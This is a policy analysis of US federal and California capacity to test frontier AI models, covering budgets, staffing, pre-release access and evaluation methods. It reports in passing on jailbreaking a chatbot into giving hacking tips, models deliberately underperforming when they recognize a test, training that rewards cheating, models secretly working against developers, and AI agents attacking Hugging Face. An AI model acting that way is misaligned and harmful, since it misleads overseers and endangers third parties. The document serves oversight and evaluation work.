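The appropriators were moving the other way on NIST as a whole. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee's Democrats say in a summary that the bill gives NIST's research programs $725 million, excluding community projects. That is about 15% below the $857 million of 2024, before inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice,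 Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, among other fields.

If Congress authorized $20 million for CAISI and cut NIST to the House level, NIST could give CAISI the extra $10 million only by taking it from other research, unless appropriators reserved new money for the center. NIST faced the same choice in 2024, with smaller sums.

### How far $10 million goes

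At $250,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 40 people if all of it went to staff. An evaluation office could employ fewer, because it also has to pay for computing, contractors and secure facilities. If those took 40% of the budget, the rest would pay for 24 people. The table uses both assumptions to estimate how many people the larger budgets under discussion could support. These estimates are not actual headcounts.

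| Annual budget | Basis | Staff if pay takes everything | Staff if pay takes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's maximum for fiscal 2026 | 40 | 24 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 80 | 48 |
| $60 million | Six times CAISI's budget, slightly above UK AISI's | 240 | 144 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the need | 400 | 240 |

The estimated cost per person could be too high or too low. If SB 53's $2 million included the $250,000 for consultants that the Department of Justice later mentioned, each position cost about $219,000, and $10 million would pay for 45 people. But the department was hiring lawyers, analysts and legal secretaries. Specialists who could also work for an AI company would probably cost more, and at $400,000 each, $10 million would pay for only 25.

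Britain's UK AISI has "almost six times the funding of CAISI" and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the comparison uses CAISI's $10 million, the British budget is a little under $60 million a year. On these ratios, UK AISI would have a little under twice as much money per employee, which leaves more for computing, outside research or higher pay.

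Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Money may explain the difference, but so may the fact that UK AISI has more influence within its own government, while the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. A larger budget would let CAISI test more models, but it would not make government or industry act on the results.

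California could have funded a body on the scale of Britain's by charging developers. If five companies had split an annual cost of $60 million, each would have paid $12 million, or up to 12% of the computing cost of one covered model. That is a substantial charge, but modest compared with the cost of building frontier models every year. The legislature would first have had to give the Division a duty to test models, because under the July text the Division could recover only the cost of the duties it already had.

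## Hiring people who can test models

Testing frontier models requires people from fields that rarely overlap, and most of them could earn more at an AI company. The AISI had about a dozen employees in late 2024. Its successor probably had around 30 by mid-2026, compared with roughly 100 at the British institute. SB 1047 would have given California a nine-member board, but it didn't specify how many staff the board would have or what they would earn.

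### What the testers do

Machine learning engineers build and run the tests. They write the software that gives a model its task and tools, repeats the test many times and records every step. They spend much of their effort making sure that the model itself caused a failure, rather than a crashed program, poor instructions or a missing tool.

Biologists and chemists write the questions about weapons and judge the answers. An engineer may find a model's laboratory instructions convincing even if they would not work. The specialists also need to know what is already in textbooks because SB 1047, for example, would not have counted harms from publicly available information.

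Cybersecurity testing needs both attackers and defenders. People who have broken into systems build the practice networks and judge how far the model got, while people who have defended real networks can tell whether a company would have noticed the attack. Testers also attack the model's own safeguards. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a computer scientist named Davies says his team at UK AISI took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The company then tries to fix the weakness and reports back, so the testers have to be available for the next round.

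Finally, someone has to design the experiments, deciding, preferably before anyone has seen the results, how many attempts the model gets, what to compare it with, and which result would count as dangerous. This work has become harder as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human prompting, have replaced chatbots as the main thing to test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, and could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

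Reading every step takes a lot of labor. If a tester needs 15 minutes to read the record of one attempt, 500 attempts take 125 hours, or more than three working weeks. Software can do a first pass, but someone still has to check the software.

### Who worked at the AISI in 2024

Araujo and colleagues put the institute's staff at "around a dozen" in October 2024, eleven months after the government announced the institute. NIST had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). About one in every 280 NIST employees therefore worked at the institute.

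The institute had many leaders for its size. Besides Kelly, it had a chief technology officer from February 2024 and five more executives from April, according to MeriTalk. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) gives the previous jobs of the April group.

| Leader | Job at the AISI | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | The White House, as an economic adviser |
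| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | The University of Southern California, where he ran an AI division |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | The Economic Development Administration |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
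| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | The White House science office |

If the October count included all seven, only about five other people worked there. Several of the seven had jobs that involved no testing. Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, handled relations with civil society groups, according to the Commerce Department, and Latonero worked with foreign governments. A new institute needs people to do such work, especially if it depends on companies' goodwill, but that left fewer than a dozen staff to test models.

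Christiano was the most important hire for evaluation. He had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. His job at the AISI was to oversee evaluations of models for national security risks. That June, NIST (2024) told its advisory committee that the team came from frontier laboratories, academia and government, and worked from offices in San Francisco and Washington.

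With so few people, the institute could have had only one or two specialists in each field. A single resignation could have left it with nobody to judge models' answers to biology questions.

### The cuts of 2025

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025, and Kelly announced her departure from the AISI in early February. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, about 15% of its employees. The targets were workers on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the AISI's staff were still in that period, and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

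The institute survived, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026. The figure of 500 came from a plan and doesn't count the jobs NIST actually lost. The episode exposed a weakness that any new testing office would share. Almost everyone there is a recent hire in the first year, so a government that dismisses its newest employees can empty the office without singling it out.

The Commerce Department sent out layoff notices in October 2025, during a government shutdown. HotNews.ro's *Concedierile lui Trump amenință să compromită planul de acțiune al Casei Albe*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by Axios, puts the number at NIST at fewer than 40. The NIST layoffs affected the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers, and the Baldrige program, which promotes good management. Neither program tests AI models. A judge had temporarily blocked the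 layoffs that week, so some of these jobs may not have been cut.

### CAISI's leaders and size in 2026

In March 2026, CAISI publicly invited AI experts to work there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The following month, the administration removed Collin Burns, whom it had just chosen to lead CAISI. Burns was unusually well qualified because he had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic.

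Accounts of Burns's removal differ. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding at the time. Transformer says he was four days into the job and attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the White House acted after it realized that he had worked at Anthropic, a job listed on his LinkedIn profile.

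If the Post is right, the reason matters more for recruitment than the loss of one director. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work at frontier laboratories, and an administration that treats a job at a leading one as a disqualification gives them a reason not to apply.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and had most recently been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned after three months, which the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

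By then the center had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST web page lists much the same work as before.

CAISI's size in 2026 can only be estimated by comparison with UK AISI, which had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The Star. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would give CAISI at most about 33 people. If CAISI had 30, its staff had more than doubled since October 2024 on the same annual appropriation, perhaps helped by a federal loan that Transformer says brought its funds to about $15 million in 2026. Turmoil in its leadership evidently did not stop the center from growing, although the Associated Press reports that some staff have left.

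Even small losses matter at a center of 30 people. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Those three would be a tenth of the staff. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more influence and money. Either way, the center would have three fewer senior people to run or check tests unless it replaced them.

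### Government pay and laboratory pay

The top salary on the General Schedule, the federal government's main pay scale for professional staff, was $195,200 in 2025, even in the most expensive cities. NIST has its own, broader pay bands, but the same ceiling generally applies. Agencies can pay more for certain senior scientific posts and for jobs that the Office of Personnel Management accepts as critical, but the usual limit for those was about $250,000.

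In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to run its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus shares. The salary alone is nearly three times the ordinary ceiling on federal salaries, and the shares can be worth more than the salary. Many testers at AI companies earn less than this senior post offered, but even half that salary would be well above what most federal scientists can earn.

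California would have been at a greater disadvantage in hiring. The state's highest non-managerial grade for technology specialists paid at most about $145,000 a year. The estimate of $250,000 per position for SB 53 included costs besides salaries. California has made pay exceptions for scarce skills, such as letting CalPERS, the state's public pension fund, set its own pay for investment managers. SB 1047 contained no such exception for AI specialists.

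| Job | Approximate annual pay |
|---|---|
| California technology specialist, highest non-managerial grade | up to $145,000 |
| Federal professional, ordinary ceiling in 2025 | $195,200 |
| Federal critical post, usual ceiling in 2025 | $250,000 |
| OpenAI head of preparedness, advertised in 2025 | $555,000 plus shares |

Pay is not the only factor in hiring, though. Even Ball (2025), who argues for private oversight of AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the American and British institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people who accepted obstacles such as fixed pay scales and slow hiring in order to serve the public. Davies, for example, chose UK AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

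Slow hiring is easier to fix than low pay. At the end of 2023 the Office of Personnel Management allowed agencies to hire AI specialists directly, without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. This could shorten the wait for a job offer, but it did not raise pay.

Kratsios wants to recruit experts for what he called "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. People may well accept a pay cut for two years that they would refuse for twenty, but short stays mean constant turnover. An office of 30 people who each stay two years has to hire 15 every year, and if a new tester needs three months to learn the systems, the office loses an eighth of the staff time it pays for. Fifteen people also leave each year, and many will want to work for the companies they have been testing, which gives them a reason to go easy on those companies' models.

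### The Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047's conflict-of-interest rules applied to the Board. The final text barred members from having a financial interest, when appointed or during their term, in any entity "subject to regulation by the board". It also barred them from taking up an occupation incompatible with the role or accepting instructions from anyone.

Each of the governor's five seats was reserved for a particular kind of member:

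- a member of the open-source community;
- a member of the AI industry;
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- an expert in AI safety;
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The Speaker's two seats were for academics with expertise in AI, while the Senate Rules Committee could have appointed anyone to its two.

The ban on financial interests would have limited who could fill the industry seat. A researcher employed by a company that trained covered models would have had a financial interest in it, so the seat would have had to go to someone from a smaller firm or a former employee with no remaining shares. Getting rid of shares in a private company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can be difficult. The ban also had no minimum amount, so a professor with a few shares in Google's parent company might have had to sell them if Google trained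 a covered model.

Even so, California's rule was better targeted than the White House's reported objection to where Burns had worked. The rule concerned what a person currently stood to gain, so a former Anthropic researcher who had given up any stake in the company could have served on the Board.

The bill gave the Board only limited independence. It barred members from taking instructions, but they would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. A governor could therefore have dismissed an appointee over a vote. The executive officer would also have served at the governor's pleasure. The specific ban on financial interests covered only members, although California's general conflict-of-interest law would have applied to the executive officer too. Because the bill said only that the governor "may" appoint an executive officer, the Board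 could have started without one.

The bill did not specify the number of staff, their qualifications or their pay, or whether the members themselves would receive a salary. These omissions are common in legislation because departments usually settle staffing through the state budget. But they meant that the bill guaranteed California nine members to approve decisions without guaranteeing any staff to do the technical work behind them.

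### Nearness to Silicon Valley

California had one obvious advantage in hiring because many of the leading AI companies are in the San Francisco Bay Area, as are Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. A state office could have recruited people unwilling to move to Washington and invited professors to work for it one day a week.

The AISI had already opened an office in San Francisco, and two of its five executives appointed in April 2024 came from California universities. The state would have competed with the federal institute for the same people in the same city, apparently while offering lower salaries. Being near the AI laboratories helps with recruiting, but it also makes testers easier to lose, because they can accept a better offer from a laboratory without moving house.

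The federal institute also had a much better start because it could draw on NIST's measurement experience and its personnel and legal offices, as well as a consortium of more than 280 organizations. GovOps, a general administrative agency, had no comparable background in testing.

GovOps would have had to issue its first regulations within a year of the Board being formed. The AISI, even with all of NIST's advantages, had taken eleven months to reach about a dozen staff. Matching that pace would have been a good result for California, and some of its recruits would have had to be lawyers and administrators. But reviewing documents takes only a few specialists, and the Office of Emergency Services' later recruitment of Michael Chen suggests that California could have hired that many.

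### Whether part-time experts are enough

The Board's nine members could have filled part of the gap themselves. If each had worked two days a month, a reasonable amount for a professor or a security consultant, they would have contributed 216 days a year in total, about as much as one full-time employee.

That time could still have been valuable, since an hour with a good cybersecurity expert might be enough to find a serious flaw in a developer's test. Approving regulations also suits a board, because it requires judgment from several perspectives a few times a year. The AISI itself used a Stanford professor as an adviser in 2024.

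The members' expertise in each area would have been limited, however. The weapons seat covered four kinds of weapon, and a nuclear engineer is not qualified to assess a test of virology skills. The two academics might have specialized in anything from robotics to the theory of learning. There could have been only one member, or none, qualified to assess a filing about biological risk.

Part-time members could not have done the repetitive work either. At 15 minutes each, the 500 attempts in the earlier example would take more than 15 eight-hour days, most of the time one member gives in a year, and a frontier model needs tests in several fields. Testers also have to keep the software working, and a board that meets monthly cannot repeat tests within days of a developer changing its safeguards, as testers often must.

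At $250,000 per position, five full-time specialists would have cost California $1.25 million a year. With the Board's guidance, they could probably have reviewed developers' tests competently and told GovOps which claims deserved a closer look. To rerun those tests across cyber, biological and chemical risks, the state would have needed a staff closer in size to CAISI's 30 people, or outside auditors.

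## Getting access to a model before release

Testers can work on an unreleased model only if the company lets them. The federal institute gets unreleased models because developers agree to supply them. SB 1047 would have given California legal rights to documents about a model, but not to the model itself.

### Five levels of access

Anyone can test the public product without permission, but only after release. These tests show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, though refusals are hard to interpret. If a chatbot refuses to write a computer worm, it may lack the skill, or the company may have trained it to refuse.

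At the next level, the company lets testers send requests to an early version of the model that stays on its own computers. Testers may find a problem early enough for the company to fix it. But the early version may differ from the one customers get. The company can also see the requests and learn what the tests contain. And it can limit the number of requests, and with fewer attempts at each task, testers are more likely to miss something the model can do only occasionally.

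A company can also supply a version with reduced safeguards. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous questions and answers, and the company can switch them off. Others are refusals built into the model by training, and removing those usually requires training a separate version. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some external safeguards when they tested each other's public models, and they published the results in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

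Testing a version without safeguards helps show whether a model scores low because it refuses tasks or because it lacks the skill. If that version completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the ordinary version completes two, the model has the skill, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. If both versions complete two, the model is probably weak at hacking. Testers who had only the ordinary version would see the same score in both cases. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

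Deeper access includes the model's internal reasoning and information about its training. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and companies often hide these steps from customers or show only a summary. The full text may reveal that a model recognized a test and deliberately did badly, although models do not always write down what led to an answer. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a good score unreliable, or whether the training rewarded cheating. Testers may also get checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which show when a behavior first appeared. But the company usually selects the records, so testers may not know what is missing.

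The last level is access to the weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. With their own copy, testers can work without the company watching and can repeat a test on the same model a year later. They can also fine-tune it to see what a thief might get it to do. They could not learn from the weights what data the company used or how well the product's external filters work. Developers have good reason to refuse this level of access, because a spy could steal any extra copy.

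### The agreements of August 2024

The AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a memorandum with each company set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

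The announcement promised access before release but did not specify the level of access. It did not mention internal reasoning, training data, weights or versions with reduced safeguards.

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. The announcement also leaves out how long the agreements would last, which models counted as major, how many days the institute would have for testing, and how either side could withdraw. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could presumably have stopped supplying models at any time, and the institute could have stopped testing them.

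An institute that can lose its access so easily has a reason to keep the companies happy. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the first AI safety institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

The California Senate held its final vote on SB 1047 the day the AISI announced the agreements. In a statement quoted by SC Magazine, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was "important that this happens at the national level". OpenAI had opposed the California bill, but it was voluntarily giving the federal government more than the bill would have required it to give the state.

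### The federal position in 2026

The institute kept its access after the change of president. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but does not give the new terms.

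By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements, although NIST does not report how many were done before release.

CAISI had also gained deeper access than the 2024 announcement promised. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, though the announcement does not require them to. The agreements supported testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies could take part, so testers might compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

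On 3 August the White House said it had finalized a voluntary testing framework. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework covers hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it gave CAISI any more access than it already had.

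In late September six companies signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep that promise by choosing a private firm, without giving the government anything. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither is among the five companies in NIST's two announcements.

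According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for much more in June: mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman then said OpenAI would give outsiders similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

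Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Embedded evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. Even a tester with a copy of the weights could not see from them how a company makes these decisions.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

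The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about reporting. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the whole text.

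OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they might see, depending on the assessment, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. NIST has not described CAISI as having access to any of these.

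Apollo's assignment shows why such access matters. Its team of six would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. One claim the team would check is that training did not encourage the models to do so. Testers cannot establish that from a model's answers alone, because they also have to know what the training rewarded.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. He considers the four organizations good choices but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or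 Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to speak to employees. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond those it has already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

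Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Two METR employees and a third researcher investigated OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face. They had only six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgment than human researchers.

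These pledges gave the government no new right to access a model or see the evaluators' unpublished findings. If the companies keep their pledges, private evaluators may learn more than CAISI about how frontier models are trained.

### What California would have held

SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the Attorney General a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol before training began. The developer could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. Safety might well have justified redacting the details of a biological weapons test, so the redacted copy could have lacked what a reviewer most needed. But the Attorney General could have requested the full version, and the bill exempted both versions from public records requests.

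The same arrangement applied to the annual audit reports, starting in 2026. The developer would publish a redacted report and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could request the unredacted version.

Safety incidents had the shortest deadline: a developer would have had to report one within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Reportable incidents included theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The duty applied whether or not the model had been released, so the state could have learned about an escape during testing months before the public could use the model.

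Federal guidance only recommends such reports. In October 2026, NIST and two other agencies issued ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. These include notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices as voluntary.

The developer would have had to keep records of its own tests, detailed enough for others to repeat them, for as long as the model was available plus five years. These would have been the most useful records for a tester, but the California Legislature did not require the developer to send them to the state or to give anyone who wanted to repeat the tests access to the model.

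The final bill did not give any state office access to the model itself. The Attorney General could access the protocol, the audit report and certain records from companies that operate large computing clusters. GovOps and the Board of Frontier Models could write and approve rules, but they had no right to inspect a model. The July draft did not give the Division that right either.

A lawsuit might have offered another route. California's discovery rules let each side in a civil case ask to inspect and test relevant items that the other side holds, and a judge might have applied them to a model. But the Attorney General would first have needed grounds to sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, months after the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro, he called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

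The bill would also have barred developers from preventing employees from disclosing information to the Attorney General, or punishing them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These disclosures might have given him better information than a redacted protocol, but only if someone came forward.

### A release in two weeks

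In this example, a developer has finished training a covered model and plans to release it in two weeks. It has the kind of agreement with the federal institute that NIST described in May 2026. SB 1047 is in force, and the developer has used the model only for training and evaluation. The table shows what each government would have.

| Time | Federal institute | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
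| During the two weeks before release | An early version, perhaps with reduced safeguards, if the developer supplies it; results from the institute's own tests | The redacted protocol, or the full one on request; any incident reports; the latest audit report, if there is one |
| On release day | The public product, and whatever results the institute has finished | The same documents, and the public product on the same terms as any customer |
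| 30 days after release | Results from any further tests | Also the developer's first statement of compliance, and any new incident reports |

Two weeks would give the institute only ten working days. If testers spent two of them setting up the model and two writing up the results, six would remain. Three people reading for eight hours a day would then have 144 hours, enough for 576 records at 15 minutes each. They could cover about 500 attempts in one field, such as hacking, with little time left for biology or chemistry. If the developer changed the model's safeguards in the second week, some of those results would already be out of date.

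The bill did not require developers to announce a release, so the Attorney General might not know that one was coming. His copy of the protocol could also be out of date, because a developer had 30 days to send him an updated version after a material change. If a developer changed its tests a week before release, he might not receive the new version until 23 days after release.

The compliance statement would give the Attorney General the outcome of the developer's own assessment and contact details for any third parties the developer relied on to validate its compliance. He could ask those third parties questions, but the bill did not require them to share their results.

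If California's attorney general believed before release that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, he could ask a court to block its release. The US AI Safety Institute could not do that, but it was much more likely to have test results that would support the case.

The compliance statement would have been due earlier if the developer's own engineers had used the model for ordinary work before release. Under the final bill, the 30-day deadline ran from the first use, including internal use, for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. If engineers had started writing company software with the model six weeks before release, the statement would have been due 12 days before release. The Attorney General could then have read the developer's assessment and requested the full protocol before the public got the model, but he would still have had no way to test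 it.

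## Running tests for dangerous capabilities

In late 2024 the AISI used its access agreements to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with UK AISI before their release. The technical reports on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) are detailed enough for a reader to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are outdated, but evaluators still use much the same steps.

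### Turning a harm into tasks

An evaluation starts with a harm, such as an attacker using a model to break into a power company. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators list the skills the attacker would need and write tasks for each one. UK AISI listed nine hacking skills and tested Sonnet on six of them, including finding weaknesses in software and moving through a network. It left out tricking people into giving access, writing malicious software, and knowledge of the systems that run critical infrastructure, all of which could matter in an attack on a power company.

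Most of the hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the hacker has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either submits the right text or doesn't. The AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional-level competitions. The competition records show how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

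The solutions to public tasks may be in a model's training data, so UK AISI had experts write 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, possibly because some of the public ones were in its training data, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

Biology is harder to turn into tasks because a realistic test of weapons work would itself be dangerous. The AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. They cover laboratory skills that a weapon-maker would share with any other biologist, such as reading DNA sequences and working out why a procedure failed. The AISI acknowledged that it had not tested the models' knowledge of biological weapons.

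### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score on a test depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it gets. People who misuse a released model have months to write better instructions, add tools and try again, so evaluators try to get the best performance they can before release, a practice they call elicitation.

Both institutes ran the models as agents. Software gave the model a task, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command in a sealed virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the AISI's hacking tests. Staff first tried the setup on practice tasks and read the records to find out what was holding the model back. They adjusted the instructions and tools before running the full test.

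Testers could wrongly conclude that a model was worse than human experts if they tested it without tools. On 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet scored significantly below experts when it answered unaided, but slightly above them when it had programming tools for biology.

The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling its tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote their instructions and added ways for it to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they fixed more of them and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher.

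An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, so the AISI gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 succeeded in about 35% of its attempts but solved 45% of the challenges at least once. It solved two challenges only once in ten attempts, so even a ten-attempt test could easily have missed its ability to solve them.

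Someone asking a biology question often can't check the answer so easily. The AISI therefore also tried asking o1 each question 20 times and taking its most frequent answer. On 33 questions about assembling pieces of DNA, o1 matched human experts with this method but fell short of them with single answers. The AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost of getting 12,000 answers from each model.

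### When the task is at fault

A flawed task can make a capable model look weak. In some of UK AISI's tests, a model found the hidden text but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. Staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as successes. They also found that one tool kept timing out and that the instructions left out the target computer's name. Fixing those two faults raised the scores.

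Some faults are harder to trace. In UK AISI's software tests, the system labeled some attempts "incomplete" without recording whether the model or the equipment had failed. Most of these were corrected, but UK AISI warned that some might still bias its results.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, since it can reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. To measure this effect, the AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. On four of the five types of question, o1 and the other models generally scored lower. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and the automatic grading gave no credit for them. A biologist has to decide whether an error of that size would matter in a laboratory.

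A test can also be so easy that good models all score about the same. In October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, two of which they thought were probably too easy for current models. The institutes used those two anyway because they mainly wanted to practice running tests together.

### Comparisons and margins of error

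A score of 32.5% means little by itself, so the institutes compared each model with earlier models or with people. The public already has the earlier models, so any difference suggests what a new release would add. For the biology questions, the AISI used the scores of PhD-level experts. The experts had been allowed to skip questions and the models had not, so the AISI gave the experts the score expected from guessing on each question they skipped.

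None of this measures how much a model helps a person. That takes an uplift study, which compares how one group performs a laboratory task with the model and another performs it with only ordinary resources such as the internet. The AISI recommended such studies but did not report any for either model, and said it remained uncertain what o1's biology scores meant for real-world risk. Because SB 1047 did not count harms from publicly available information, California would have needed something close to an uplift study to show that a model was dangerous, which neither report provided.

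The institutes also reported a standard error for each test to show how much chance could have affected the result. The standard error is the spread of the scores across tasks divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges, or 32.5%, with a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of that score gives a range of about 18% to 47%. Halving that range would take four times as many challenges.

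The best earlier model scored 35%, solving only one more challenge than Sonnet, which was no real advantage on a test this small. When the AISI tested Sonnet again for the December report, Sonnet solved 14 challenges.

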